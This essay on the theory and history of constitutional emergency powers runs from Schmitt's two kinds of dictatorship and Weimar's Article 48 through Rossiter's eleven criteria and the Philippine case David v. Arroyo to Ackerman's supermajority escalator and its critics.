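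In practice, a popular president can combine the two mergers. He can claim the powers of a commissarial dictator because the constitution grants them. If someone objects that he has exceeded those powers, he can reply that the whole people elected him and that he speaks for them, so each claim makes up for the weakness of the other. The four questions are useful here because he can't answer them without saying which authority he is relying on.

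Schmitt never gave up the distinction in print. In 1926, four years after *Political Theology*, he still defined the two kinds separately. In 1928 he reissued the 1921 text almost unchanged, though he gave a printing constraint as the reason. McCormick's charge is therefore too strong if it means that Schmitt forgot his own definitions, but it is much more convincing as a criticism of how he used them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in his later Weimar writings, his stated aim of defending the constitution is at times hard to distinguish from a call for a more authoritarian constitution.

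The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben rejects the attempt to understand emergencies as dictatorships. In *State of Exception* (2003), he argues that Schmitt used the two kinds of dictatorship to keep emergency power connected to law, one through a commission and the other through constituent power. Agamben thinks this connection is a fiction. He sees a state of exception as a space without law, where nobody can say whether officials are applying the law or breaking it.

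Agamben also thinks Schmitt chose the wrong Roman model. He prefers the *iustitium*, a standstill of the law that often followed the Senate's ultimate decree. The *iustitium* suspended the rules restraining the existing magistrates without creating a new office. This fits many modern emergencies, in which the same government stays in office with fewer limits and nobody receives a commission as dictator.

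A defender of Schmitt's distinction can reply that Agamben has described one bad kind of emergency and treated it as the only kind. The Prussian law of 1851 let officials suspend only certain numbered articles, so a person could still point to a right that remained in force. Lazar argues from Rome that other officials, custom and the need for cooperation keep restraining a ruler when the law does not, which also counts against the idea of a space with no constraints at all. If every emergency were equally lawless, Cincinnatus and Sulla would differ only in temperament. Agamben's criticism is most convincing where no court or legislature can check what officials do, because a list of suspended articles is then little help to the person under arrest.

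### Schmitt and the Nazis

Schmitt had not supported the Nazis before 1933, but he joined them once Hitler was in power and quickly became so influential that people called him the regime's "Crown Jurist". He defended Hitler's killings of political opponents and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. He lost his position in 1936, after academic rivals accused him of converting to Nazism to advance his career. After the war, the Allies detained and questioned him as a possible defendant at Nuremberg. He never repented and never got another university post.

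Scholars disagree about why Schmitt supported the Nazi regime, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Joseph Bendersky and George Schwab stress ambition and opportunism, and deny that his ideas led him to it. David Dyzenhaus and William Scheuerman argue that his hostility to liberal law and his antisemitism disposed him to support the regime. The encyclopedia describes their case as strong. The two explanations are compatible, since an ambitious man may find it easier to join a movement he partly agrees with.

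How far anyone should trust the theory depends on whether Schmitt's Weimar work can be separated from his later conduct. Writers sympathetic to him hold that it can, and that it explains what a liberal constitution needs in order to survive. Others see a continuous line from his ideas about law and sovereignty to fascism. Judging by the two books, the answer depends on which idea one borrows. The distinction between restoring a constitution and founding one draws on Bodin, Rousseau and Sieyès, and a dictator's critics can use it as easily as the dictator can. Schmitt's 1922 account of the sovereign is much less useful to critics, because that sovereign needs no one's permission to act.

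The 1921 book also makes a troubling claim, that a dictator's task gets its clear content from a concrete enemy whom he must eliminate. This requirement is strange, because Roman dictators also held elections and hammered in ritual nails. Schmitt's wider definition in his 1926 article refers to overcoming an abnormal state of affairs and does not mention an enemy. Anyone who uses the distinction can leave the enemy out, and has good reason to, given whom Schmitt was willing to treat as an enemy after 1933.

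## Weimar's Article 48 and the criteria drawn from its failure, 1919 to 1948

The Weimar constitution of August 1919 gave Germany's president emergency powers in Article 48. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*, the constitution's main author, Hugo Preuss, and many of his fellow drafters wanted to replace the authoritarian empire with a government closer to those of America and Britain. By 1933 the republic's enemies had used Article 48 to turn it into a dictatorship. Between 1937 and 1948, three political scientists in the United States, Carl Friedrich, Frederick Watkins and Clinton Rossiter, tried to work out which rules would make such powers safe.

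### What the president could do

Article 48 applied when public safety and order were seriously disturbed or endangered. The president could then take the measures necessary to restore them, with the army if he needed it. For this purpose he could suspend, wholly or in part, seven basic rights:

- personal liberty (Article 114)
- the inviolability of the home (Article 115)
- the secrecy of letters, telegrams and telephone calls (Article 117)
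- freedom of expression (Article 118)
- freedom of assembly (Article 123)
- freedom of association (Article 124)
- property (Article 153)

The chancellor or a minister had to countersign every presidential order, and the cabinet depended on the confidence of the Reichstag, the elected national parliament. The president also had to inform the Reichstag of each measure at once and revoke it if the Reichstag demanded this. Rossiter's *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) counts only two such demands in thirteen years. The Reichstag made the first on 16 December 1921, against a decree issued during that autumn's wave of political violence. The first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, revoked the decree a week later.

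This check was weak because Article 25 let the president dissolve the Reichstag, the body responsible for checking him. Germany then had no sitting parliament until after new elections.

The last section of Article 48 called for a national law to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one. Preuss thought it could wait for a calmer time. When that time came in the mid-1920s, most politicians lost interest, and after 1930 there was no majority to pass it. Schmitt wrote in his 1926 article in Endnotes that until such a law existed, the president could take any measure the circumstances required, without the defined limits of an ordinary state-of-siege law. Rossiter lists Schmitt among the opponents of the proposed law.

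Preuss and the jurist Richard Grau held that the president could infringe no constitutional article other than the seven listed in Article 48. Schmitt attacked this strict view in his 1928 foreword, and he and his colleague Erwin Jacobi had already argued against it in 1924. They argued that the president had to leave intact only a minimum of organisation, namely the presidency, the cabinet and the Reichstag, because Article 48 itself relied on these three.

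Rossiter thinks practice was closer to Schmitt's reading even when German democracy was at its strongest. Article 105 banned exceptional courts, for example, but governments set up special courts to try rebels, and judges upheld them by distinguishing "special" from "exceptional". Judges also let the president or the Reichstag decide whether an emergency existed, and would strike down a decree only for an obvious misreading of the legal requirements or a wilful misuse of the power for another purpose.

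### Emergencies that ended, 1919 to 1924

In the republic's first five years, governments used Article 48 more than 130 times, mostly against uprisings. Some uses were almost perfect examples of commissarial dictatorship. In April 1920 the government of the small state of Saxony-Gotha tried to set up a soviet. The national government sent a commissioner, who ruled the state with dictatorial powers while organising elections for a new assembly. He then left, and the national government annulled all his emergency measures.

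Other cases went less well, often because of the army. When right-wing rebels under Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin in March 1920, Ebert did not trust his soldiers to fight them, and a general strike by the trade unions defeated the rebellion. In the autumn of 1923 the army moved against left-wing governments in Saxony and Thuringia. Schmitt notes that the military commander forbade the Saxon parliament to meet. In Bavaria, where Hitler attempted his own coup that November, the appointed commissioner cared more about restoring the Bavarian monarchy than about defending the republic.

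Ebert also widened what counted as an emergency. In October 1922 he used Article 48 to ban speculation in foreign currency. The drafters had meant the article for riots and rebellions, but inflation was arguably as dangerous to the republic, and hardly anyone objected. After that, a president could use Article 48 to do much of the Reichstag's ordinary work.

To deal with the worst of the inflation, however, governments preferred an enabling act, a law by which parliament lends its lawmaking power to the cabinet. The historian Stibbe traces this preference to the First World War, when the centrist parties concluded that a temporary dictatorship on parliament's terms was better than full powers for the army and could even strengthen parliamentary democracy.

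The act of 13 October 1923 gave Chancellor Gustav Stresemann's cabinet sweeping economic powers and allowed it to disregard basic rights. It did not allow changes to working hours, pensions or unemployment benefits, and the Reichstag could revoke any decree. The act was to expire on 31 March 1924, or sooner if the parties in the government changed, so any coalition partner could end it by leaving. The Social Democrats left on 2 November, and the act lapsed after three weeks and 36 decrees, including those that created a new currency.

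A second act, in December, ran for ten weeks under Chancellor Wilhelm Marx. It protected basic rights and required the cabinet to discuss each decree with parliamentary committees, but unlike the first act, it did not lapse if the coalition changed. When it expired, the currency was stable and the budget workable, and ordinary parliamentary government resumed. Rossiter considers this about the best recorded case of emergency lawmaking.

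Rossiter reports, without making much of it, that Marx obtained the two-thirds majority for his act by threatening to dissolve the Reichstag and govern through Article 48, and that Ebert did dissolve it the next spring when deputies began to criticise Marx's decrees. Democrats thus used the threat of dissolution to protect emergency decrees six years before anyone used it against the republic.

### Government by decree, 1930 to 1932

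Between January 1925 and July 1930 governments used Article 48 only to repeal old decrees. After the Depression began, the last coalition with a majority broke up in March 1930 over the cost of unemployment insurance, and Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party became chancellor without a majority. The president was now Paul von Hindenburg, a field marshal from the old imperial army.

On 16 July 1930 the Reichstag voted 256 to 193 against Brüning's plan to cover the budget deficit, and Hindenburg put much the same plan into force by decree. Two days later the Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to annul the decree. As Weimarer Republik's *July 1930* recounts, Brüning withdrew the decree, had Hindenburg dissolve the Reichstag at once, and then brought it back in modified form as another emergency decree. In the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

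Brüning had followed the letter of Article 48 by revoking the decree, but the Reichstag had learned that forcing another revocation could lead to another dissolution. According to Weimarer Republik's *December 1930*, this was why the Social Democrats voted that month against repealing a new set of austerity decrees. They disliked Brüning but kept him in office because they feared the result of another election.

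Histories of the republic usually give these figures for the period:

| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees | Reichstag sittings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 | 94 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 | 13 |

The decrees in the table add up to 115, while *Article 48 (Weimar Constitution)* counts 109 for the same three years. Both numbers understate the change, because one decree could cover what would otherwise have taken many laws. The decree of 8 December 1931 cut wages, prices, rents and interest rates, and Weimarer Republik's *December 1931* notes that it also banned political associations from wearing uniforms.

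Brüning needed the president's signature for every decree. In May 1932 he still won a confidence vote in the Reichstag by 287 to 257. But Hindenburg, a landowner from the old Prussian nobility, heard that Brüning planned to divide bankrupt eastern estates among the unemployed, and he refused to sign. Brüning could not govern without the president's signature, so he resigned even though he still had a majority. Franz von Papen, who had almost no support in the Reichstag, replaced him.

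Schmitt had supplied a theory for this kind of government in *Der Hüter der Verfassung* ("The Guardian of the Constitution", 1931). He presented the president as a neutral power above the parties, with a special claim to speak for the people because the whole nation had elected him. The president would defend the constitution mainly by using Article 48. The theory depended on the president being neutral, and Hindenburg was not.

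The Reichstag could check the president's emergency power by demanding the repeal of a decree. In September 1932 it was about to do so, and President Hindenburg dissolved it, giving the expected demand as his official reason.

### The takeover of Prussia

Prussia contained about three-fifths of Germany's people, and its Social Democratic government controlled a large police force. On 20 July 1932 Papen used Article 48 to remove that government. One decree suspended all seven rights in Berlin and the surrounding province and put the minister of defence in charge there. Another made Papen himself commissioner for Prussia, with all the powers of its government.

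Papen's stated reason was that Prussia had failed to stop the street fighting between Nazis and Communists. The violence was real, but other states were no better at stopping it, and Papen had recently made it worse by lifting Brüning's ban on the Nazi storm troopers. He had helped create the emergency that he then declared and appointed himself to deal with.

The ousted ministers sued. Schmitt represented the national government before the court for constitutional disputes, which gave a divided judgment on 25 October. It accepted that conditions in Prussia justified appointing a commissioner and that Papen could temporarily exercise the state's powers. But Papen had also named new Prussian members of the Reichsrat, the chamber in which the state governments took part in national lawmaking. The court held that a commissioner could not replace the state's lawful representatives, because this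 went beyond what restoring order required.

The court thus drew much the same line as Schmitt had in defining a commissarial dictator, who may suspend a constitution but not replace it. The ruling did not come until three months after Papen took over Prussia, and it had little practical effect because he kept control of the Prussian police. Rossiter thinks the judges could have done better "had they been a little braver", but they had no troops and little tradition of overruling governments, so a bolder ruling might have gone unenforced.

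Schmitt was not yet working for Hitler. In *Legalität und Legitimität*, published that same summer, he warned that a constitution which gave every party an equal chance at power would let its enemies take over legally and then deny that chance to everyone else. His remedy was a stronger president, but this would not help if the president himself appointed one of those enemies.

### The Reichstag Fire Decree and the Enabling Act

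Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933 and dissolved the Reichstag two days later. On 27 February the Reichstag building burned down. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended all seven rights "until further notice" and let the national government take over any state that failed to keep order. The police used it to arrest thousands of Communists and other opponents during the election campaign. Hitler's government never repealed it.

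Listing the rights that a government may suspend protects only the rights left off the list. The decree suspended no rights beyond the seven that the constitution listed, so even Preuss's strict reading would have allowed the suspensions themselves.

Hitler then wanted an enabling act of his own, which needed a two-thirds majority in the Reichstag because it would alter the constitution. When the deputies met on 23 March 1933, storm troopers were in the building and the Communist members were in prison or in hiding. The act passed by 444 to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it.

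The Enabling Act let the cabinet make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. But the cabinet could not abolish the Reichstag or the Reichsrat, and the president kept his powers. Under its sunset clause, the act would expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced the one then in office.

| Limit in the Enabling Act | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The Reichsrat must survive | Hitler's government abolished it in February 1934 |
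| The president keeps his powers | Hitler took them over when Hindenburg died in August 1934 |
| The act expires in April 1937 | The Reichstag extended it in 1937 and again in 1939, and Hitler extended it without an end date in 1943 |

In July 1933 the cabinet used the Enabling Act of 1933 to ban every party but the Nazis, so by the first renewal the Reichstag contained only Nazis and deputies sitting as their guests. The sunset clause still required a vote to renew the cabinet's power, but the cabinet had already chosen the people who would vote. The act remained in force until the Allies repealed it in September 1945. Stresemann's act of 1923 had included a very similar condition about a change of government, and it did end early, because his coalition partners could still leave the government and remain a party in parliament.

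Schmitt joined the Nazi party in May 1933 and described the Enabling Act as the provisional constitution of a new Germany. That description was probably factually accurate. He had argued in 1928 that the power to amend a constitution does not include the power to replace it. By that argument, the Reichstag could not lawfully have voted for what followed, and the act began a sovereign dictatorship. Although Schmitt had spent a decade explaining how a president could save the Weimar constitution, he did not try to defend it once it was gone.

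### Friedrich and Watkins

Carl Friedrich, a German-born professor at Harvard, had written around the time Hitler took office that Germany would remain a constitutional democracy. He admitted four years later, in the preface to his textbook, that the Nazis "make me look like a fool". That book, *Constitutional Government and Politics* (Friedrich, 1937), contains the shortest of the lists of criteria. Friedrich took it from the Roman dictatorship and then used it to judge modern constitutions:

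- someone appoints the holder of emergency power by precise constitutional forms
- the holder cannot declare the emergency himself
- the holder uses the power to defend the existing constitution and never to change it
- a strict time limit applies

Friedrich accepted the traditional claim that a Roman dictator served for at most six months, which later historians have doubted. His fourth rule does not depend on that claim, because a time limit may be a good idea even if the Romans had none.

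Friedrich also rejected Schmitt's division of dictatorships into commissarial and sovereign. He pointed out that early modern kings also used commissioners, but to break down the medieval division of powers and gather authority for themselves. When these commissioners became permanent, they turned into the royal bureaucracy. A commission therefore shows who sent someone, but not whether that person is preserving a constitution. Friedrich instead distinguished constitutional from unconstitutional dictatorship by whether limits still restrain the holder.

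No country in Friedrich's survey passed all four tests. Britain and France let a parliamentary majority decide on an emergency, but the cabinet usually leads that majority, so the holders of emergency powers in effect appoint themselves. Friedrich thought the same of Franklin Roosevelt's emergency measures in 1933. He suspected that Roosevelt would have been less sure there was a crisis if he had had to hand his powers to someone else while it lasted. No modern constitution set a firm time limit on emergency powers.

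Friedrich did not expect rules to work by themselves. He argued that a temporary concentration of power can be ended only if some power remains elsewhere to end it. He compared rules to a brake that can help a skidding vehicle back on to the road. In his account, whether a constitutional government becomes a dictatorship depends decisively on which side the army takes.

Watkins had helped Friedrich with the manuscript. In 1939 he published *The Failure of Constitutional Emergency Powers under the German Republic*, the first long study in English of how Germans had used Article 48, and in 1940 a general essay on constitutional dictatorship. His conditions resemble Friedrich's. The dictatorship should be short, always lawful, and aimed at "strict political conservatism", meaning a prompt return to the previous forms of political life. The dictator should never have the final say on whether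 the dictatorship is needed. Watkins saw no reason why a liberal state should not use absolute power to defend itself if it kept to these conditions.

### Rossiter's eleven criteria

Rossiter wrote just after the Second World War, when Britain and the United States had used enormous emergency powers and had stayed democracies. He therefore had successes to explain as well as the German failure. His eleven criteria in *Constitutional Dictatorship* fall into three groups. Those for the start of an emergency are:

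1. Use emergency powers only when they are necessary, or even indispensable, to preserve the state and its constitution.
2. Never let the people who will hold the powers decide to bring them into force.
3. Make specific arrangements for ending the powers before they begin.

Rossiter admits that the second rule has a poor record. Abraham Lincoln, whom he considers the greatest constitutional dictator, appointed himself, and Rossiter thinks he had no alternative. For the third rule he points to Britain's Emergency Powers Act of 1920, under which a proclamation of emergency lasted one month.

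The criteria for conduct during the emergency are:

4. Base every use of the powers on the constitution or the law.
5. Suspend no right and change no procedure more than the crisis strictly requires.
6. Adopt no measure that is permanent in character or effect.
7. Let the government represent every group that wants to defend the existing constitution.

The fourth rule also applies at the start, and it raises the problem of how much to write down in advance. Officials have to break the law if it provides too little for emergencies, as Machiavelli warned, but providing too much makes emergency rule tempting and easy. Rossiter thinks Article 48 provided too much and was also badly defined.

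Under the fifth rule, he is most concerned to protect the legislature, which should stay in session throughout any long emergency. He allows an exception to the sixth. If a permanent change is essential, as Lincoln's freeing of the slaves was, the government should make it openly and get the approval of the people or their representatives later. He calls the seventh a "pious hope" when one person holds the power, though an enabling act can enforce it, as Stresemann's did.

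The remaining four concern the end:

8. Hold officials responsible afterwards for everything they did with the powers.
9. Never let the holders of the powers decide when the emergency is over.
10. Do not let the powers outlast the crisis.
11. Return as completely as possible to the political conditions that existed before.

The second rule gives the decision to begin an emergency mandate to someone other than its holder, and the ninth does the same for the decision to end it.

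### Weimar judged by the eleven

Rossiter discusses Weimar under several of his eleven criteria, but not all. Each date below marks when Weimar first plainly failed a criterion, or when serious dispute over that criterion began.

| Criterion | Earliest failure in Weimar |
|---|---|
| 1. Necessity | Disputable in July 1930, clear in Prussia in July 1932 |
| 2. Someone else declares the emergency | Written into Article 48 in 1919 |
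| 3. The end arranged beforehand | Written into Article 48 in 1919 |
| 4. A basis in law | Disputed from 1920, when governments set up special courts |
| 5. No more than the crisis requires | Saxony, autumn 1923 |
| 6. Nothing permanent | The Prussian seats in the Reichsrat, summer 1932 |
| 7. A representative government | Papen's cabinet, June 1932 |
| 8. Responsibility afterwards | July 1934, when a law declared Hitler's killings legal |
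| 9. Someone else ends the emergency | July 1930, with a foretaste in 1924 |
| 10. No powers beyond the crisis | The Reichstag Fire Decree, in force until 1945 |
| 11. A return to earlier conditions | After 1930, though Germany had managed it in 1924 |

Article 48 failed the second and third criteria first, before anyone had used it. It let the president decide for himself whether public order was in danger, and it set no date by which his measures would end.

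But the republic lived with both faults for more than a decade, and Ebert gave back his emergency powers even though he had declared his emergencies without time limits. So these faults alone can't explain why the emergency of 1930 never ended. In July 1930 the republic stopped meeting the ninth criterion. Until then the Reichstag could end an emergency measure, as it had in 1921. Afterwards it could do so only by risking its own dissolution, and soon a large part of its members did not want the republic to survive. Most of the other failures came within four years.

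Rossiter similarly calls the Reichstag's vigilance the chief barrier against misuse of Article 48, and thinks its continued presence might have prevented the republic's destruction. He is right to be cautious, because after July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held a majority of the seats, so a Reichstag in permanent session could have blocked every government without being able to form one. Bad drafting made things easier for the president, but a better article would not have given the republic's supporters more votes.

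The comparison is also partly circular. Rossiter knew how Weimar had ended when he wrote his criteria, so Weimar's failure to meet them does not confirm that they would predict failure elsewhere. The difference between Germany's enabling acts of 1923 and 1933 is more useful evidence. Both acts had end dates but opposite outcomes, so the end dates cannot explain the difference.

### Objections to the criteria

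Several of the criteria rely on words such as "necessary" and "crisis" that the holder of power usually gets to interpret. Papen said Prussia was in crisis. Any government that wants emergency powers will say it needs them, and the first, fifth and tenth criteria give nobody a way to prove it wrong. Rossiter concedes in his discussion of the second criterion that legislatures are supposed to decide whether to invoke emergency powers, but the people who will use the powers always seem to decide, especially when a disciplined party majority supports them.

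This objection is serious, but it does not affect all eleven criteria equally. An outsider can check whether a decree has an expiry date, whether parliament is sitting, and whether the same person both declares the emergency and holds the power. The criteria about necessity can still work if an independent body applies them. In Germany, the courts declined to apply them, and the Reichstag lost the ability to do so.

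In *Crisis Government*, Karl Dietrich Bracher, a historian of the republic's collapse, draws a more radical lesson from Weimar. He doubts that constitutions should contain broad emergency clauses at all. "Constitutional possibilities, once established, always produce an appetite to use them," he writes. Parties and parliaments share this appetite with the executive, because they like to leave unpopular decisions to an emergency government that does not have to defend them in public. Brüning's wage cuts are a good example, since the Social Democrats could let the decrees stand without voting for them.

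Bracher prefers a broad coalition that works with parliament and the press, as in wartime Britain and Switzerland. If a country wants emergency provisions, he would have parliament declare the emergency by a vote larger than the governing majority. Bruce Ackerman later developed this idea by requiring a larger majority for each renewal. Cooperation is sound advice for a country whose main parties support the constitution, but it would not have helped Germany much in 1932, because the parties that might have cooperated no longer had enough seats.

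Rossiter accepts that the return to normal required by the eleventh criterion is never exact, and that each emergency leaves democracy "just a little more autocratic than before". He thinks this is acceptable because the alternative may be to lose the constitution altogether. John Dean, once counsel to President Nixon, found this the most chilling of Rossiter's conclusions in *Presidential Powers in Times of Emergency* (2002). If each emergency removes a little freedom and none of it is restored, a country can lose a great deal of freedom even when each emergency, judged on its own, meets the criteria.

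William Quirk raises a related problem in his introduction to the 2002 edition of Rossiter's book. Most of the criteria assume that normal conditions will return fairly soon, but the American government had announced a war on terrorism with no foreseeable end. Quirk thought most of the criteria impossible to meet in such an emergency. A government can't set an end date for a crisis it expects to be permanent, or restore conditions it doesn't expect to return.

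In some cases people would not want to return to the conditions that preceded an emergency. Before Hitler, Germany had a parliament that could not form a majority, mass unemployment and armed parties fighting in the streets. A faithful commissarial dictator in 1932 would have restored the situation that had made people ask for a dictator. When West Germany's founders wrote a new constitution in 1949, they changed the rules to produce more stable majorities. This suggests that "return" should mean returning power to institutions that can refuse the holder of emergency power, and not necessarily restoring every earlier arrangement. But that reading weakens the criterion, because it lets the holder propose improvements while handing power back.

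Kalyvas objects that dictatorship makes survival the highest end of politics, above every other value and law. Rossiter's first criterion does tie emergency powers to preservation, and a government can then describe any opponent as a threat to survival. But Rossiter holds that a free people must survive "as a free people", which is why he adds ten more criteria.

### The criteria in a Philippine court, 2006

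Lawyers have used this literature in practice. On 24 February 2006, President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo of the Philippines declared a state of national emergency in Proclamation 1017. Her government said rebel soldiers, Communist insurgents and some opposition politicians were plotting to remove or kill her. The declaration came on the twentieth anniversary of the popular uprising that brought down Ferdinand Marcos, who had ruled for years under martial law.

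Police broke up the anniversary rallies and arrested Randolf David, a university professor and newspaper columnist, without a warrant. That night they raided the offices of the *Daily Tribune*, an opposition newspaper, and took reporters' documents. Arroyo declared the emergency over on 3 March, after one week, but seven groups of petitioners had already gone to the Supreme Court.

The court's judgment of 3 May 2006, *David v. Arroyo*, includes a section on political theories of emergency power, from Locke, Rousseau and Machiavelli to Watkins and Friedrich, and reproduces all eleven of Rossiter's criteria. It also cites two American scholars, Cotter and Scott, who objected that the phrase "constitutional dictatorship" distorts the subject because dictatorship always implies suspending constitutional government. They preferred Charles McIlwain's distinction between weak government and limited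 government. In his view, a state may hold great power in an emergency as long as it follows orderly legal procedure and is politically accountable for what it does.

The judges favored McIlwain's language. They wrote that the Philippine constitution limits the president without weakening her, by giving Congress and the courts a role in an emergency. But they presented the theories only as background and never tested the proclamation against Rossiter's criteria.

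Arroyo's emergency would have failed at least two of the eleven criteria, since she both declared it and ended it. The court did not see this as a defect, because the Philippine constitution lets the president call out the armed forces when she judges it necessary. The judges asked only whether she had acted arbitrarily, and put the burden of proof on the petitioners, who had not disputed the government's account of the plot. The court therefore upheld her decision to call out the troops against lawless violence.

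The court was much stricter about what officials had done with the proclamation. It ruled that Arroyo could not use it to issue decrees with the force of law, and that declaring an emergency did not allow her to take over private businesses without authority from Congress. It also held that David's arrest, the breaking up of the rallies and the raid on the newspaper were unconstitutional. The ruling came two months after the emergency had ended and is an example of Rossiter's eighth criterion in practice.

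## Emergency constitutions proposed after 2001

Quirk pointed out that Rossiter's criteria fitted open-ended emergencies badly, and the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 produced one. In the most detailed response, *The Emergency Constitution*, the Yale law professor Ackerman (2004) designed a state of emergency that would end even if nobody could certify that the danger had passed.

### Ackerman's escalator

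Governments traditionally justify emergency powers by a threat to the state's existence, such as an invasion or a conspiracy to replace the regime. Ackerman denies that terrorism threatens an established democracy in this way, because terrorists might kill hundreds of thousands of people but could not set up a rival government and police force. He is more afraid of panic, and of the laws that politicians pass to calm it. His proposed state of emergency would therefore let the government take forceful measures for a short time, above all detaining suspects without the evidence that criminal law requires, and then require it to give up these powers.

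The president or prime minister may declare an emergency alone, but only for as long as the legislature needs to meet and consider it, which is one week if it is sitting and at most two if it is not. The emergency then lapses unless a majority votes to continue it. After that, under the "supermajority escalator", the government must seek renewal every two months, with 60 per cent of the vote the first time, 70 the second and 80 each time thereafter. In the Yale essay, the first majority vote extends the emergency for "two or three months". A shorter version in The American Prospect sets this extension at two months and adds, "I have no stake in these particular details."

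A hypothetical chamber has 435 members, like the US House of Representatives. Firm supporters of the emergency hold 290 seats, firm opponents hold 145, and everyone votes. The president declares an emergency on 1 January, while the chamber is in recess, and uses the full two weeks.

| Date of vote | Share needed | Votes needed | Result with 290 supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | Majority | 218 | Passes, continues to mid-March |
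| Mid-March | 60 per cent | 261 | Passes, continues to mid-May |
| Mid-May | 70 per cent | 305 | Fails by 15 votes, emergency ends |

The emergency ends in its fifth month, although exactly two-thirds of the chamber still support it. If the first term lasted three months, the emergency would end in the sixth month. With 305 supporters, it would last until the middle of July, when the government would need 348.

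The steps above 60 per cent can stop a single large party from renewing an emergency indefinitely. South Africa's constitution, the first to contain an escalator, has no such steps. A simple majority can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and then extend it for up to three months, and every further extension needs 60 per cent. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 per cent, so it could have kept renewing an emergency on its own. Under Ackerman's rule, almost the same share of the seats fails in May.

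A government might try to avoid the escalator by letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day. To prevent this, the scheme lowers the threshold for a new emergency only gradually, on the same two-month schedule. In the example, a new declaration would need 70 per cent in May and 60 per cent from the middle of July. The 290 supporters could then declare a new emergency, but the scheme would require another attack first.

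Ackerman expects the escalator to change how people behave well before a vote fails. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. The governing party also finds it harder to campaign as the country's saviour when the emergency depends on its opponents' votes. Legislators who dislike the powers can vote for them in the first weeks, when opposing them would hurt them politically and achieve nothing, and say later that they have supported the emergency twice and will not do so again.

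His evidence that such legislators exist is an American Civil Liberties Union scorecard that rated House members on fifteen issues. Some 150 members sided with the union on at least 70 per cent of the issues, and 131 are enough to block a 70 per cent majority. But this evidence is weak, because the USA PATRIOT Act, the main security law of 2001, passed by an overwhelming margin, and nobody knows how the 150 would vote two months after a second attack.

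The escalator also gives the government a stronger reason to hide its mistakes, because it can no longer win the vote with its own party's support alone. Ackerman therefore gives opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The governing party chooses the chair from three candidates nominated by the opposition. The committees get immediate access to all documents and report to the legislature before every renewal. After the emergency, an inquiry with an opposition majority has a year to publish its findings.

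### What the escalator leaves exposed

The scheme deliberately lets a minority of representatives end an emergency. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objects to giving a minority such an important and unpredictable decision. In the example, 131 members could end a real emergency against the wishes of 304. They might misjudge the danger or want something from the government in return for their votes.

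Ackerman's best answer is to compare his escalator with Poland's system. The Polish president can declare an emergency for ninety days and extend it once, for sixty more, with the approval of the lower house. The emergency must then end even if the danger continues. Ackerman thinks such a gap between law and reality invites lawlessness, whereas the escalator lets an overwhelming majority extend the emergency for as long as the danger lasts.

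But his own scheme leaves the same gap whenever a danger is real and a large majority still falls short of the required vote. A president with 290 votes, a real threat and no legal powers would feel much the same temptation as a Polish president on the 151st day. How often this would happen depends partly on how visible the danger is. A second bombing would probably win over the missing fifteen members quickly. If experts had inferred the threat from technical reports, those members could continue to disagree in good faith.

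The rule would also be less firm in the United States than it looks. Ackerman considers a constitutional amendment hopeless there and would settle for a framework statute, an ordinary law that sets the procedure for later decisions. Congress can change such a law by a simple majority. In May, 218 of the 290 could vote to repeal the 70 per cent rule if the Senate and the president agreed, though they would have to do so in public.

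A time limit also leaves open what the government may do in the meantime. Cole reports that by January 2004 the US government had detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals in its anti-terrorism programmes and had found none of them to be involved with al-Qaeda or the September 11 plot. It had charged only three with a terrorism-related crime, and two of those were acquitted of the terrorism charges. Apart from three people held as "enemy combatants", the government made its domestic detentions without emergency powers, so an escalator would not have applied to them. Even under the new scheme, most detentions would probably happen in the first weeks, before the higher thresholds mattered.

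Ackerman would compensate innocent detainees. Cole finds this contradictory, because if the government may lawfully detain people without suspicion, it is unclear what wrong the money would redress. More fundamentally, he thinks it immoral to lock up harmless people, even briefly, to reassure a frightened public.

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object to Ackerman's proposal on practical grounds. They think the most effective work against terrorism is often dull and continuous, such as translating and collating information. That work needs narrow powers all the time, whereas Ackerman offers broad powers for a few months. They also doubt that emergencies would stay rare. After an attack on a shopping centre that killed a dozen people, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that it did not count as an emergency. If an attack came every five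 years and each emergency lasted six months, a country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule.

### The Roman precedent

Ackerman says the Roman dictatorship inspired his system of political checks. Following Rossiter, he writes that a dictator served at most six months, that nobody could renew the term, and that none of about ninety dictators broke the rule. Van den Berge places Ackerman in a line of admirers of Rome that runs from Machiavelli through Rossiter. But De Wilde and Wilson reject the six-month limit.

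This mistake, if it is one, does not refute the escalator, because its thresholds would work the same way whether or not the Romans had a six-month rule. Ackerman also thinks the Roman office itself would be undesirable today, since a country lucky enough to have a Winston Churchill in power should not replace him with a temporary dictator when war comes. But if he is mistaken, he loses the best historical example of a formal time limit that held for three centuries. If custom and the other magistrates kept dictators in check, Rome is evidence for restraints that a constitution can protect but cannot create.

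### Suspending the law or adding to it

*The Law of the Exception*, a 2004 article by John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, compares the Roman model with its main modern alternative. In what they call the constitutional model, a constitution sets out in advance who may declare an emergency, who then holds the power and when it lapses. The ordinary law stays unchanged and comes back into force afterwards. In the legislative model, parliament responds to a crisis with an ordinary statute that delegates special powers to the executive. Established democracies have mostly chosen statutes since the Second World War, even where their constitutions contain emergency clauses.

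A statute lets parliament fit the powers to the crisis without suspending anything. But a statute without an end date stays in force until someone repeals it. Because no emergency was declared, nobody is required to end it formally, and meanwhile police forces and ministries build their routines around the new powers.

Under the Prussian law of 1851, the government could suspend the constitutional article protecting the home during a state of siege, and the article applied again when the state of siege ended. If a parliament instead rewrites its law on house searches, later governments inherit the new version. A long series of such statutes could replace one constitutional order with another without anyone claiming the power to found a new one. Schmitt's distinction is hard to apply to such a change because it involves no dictator.

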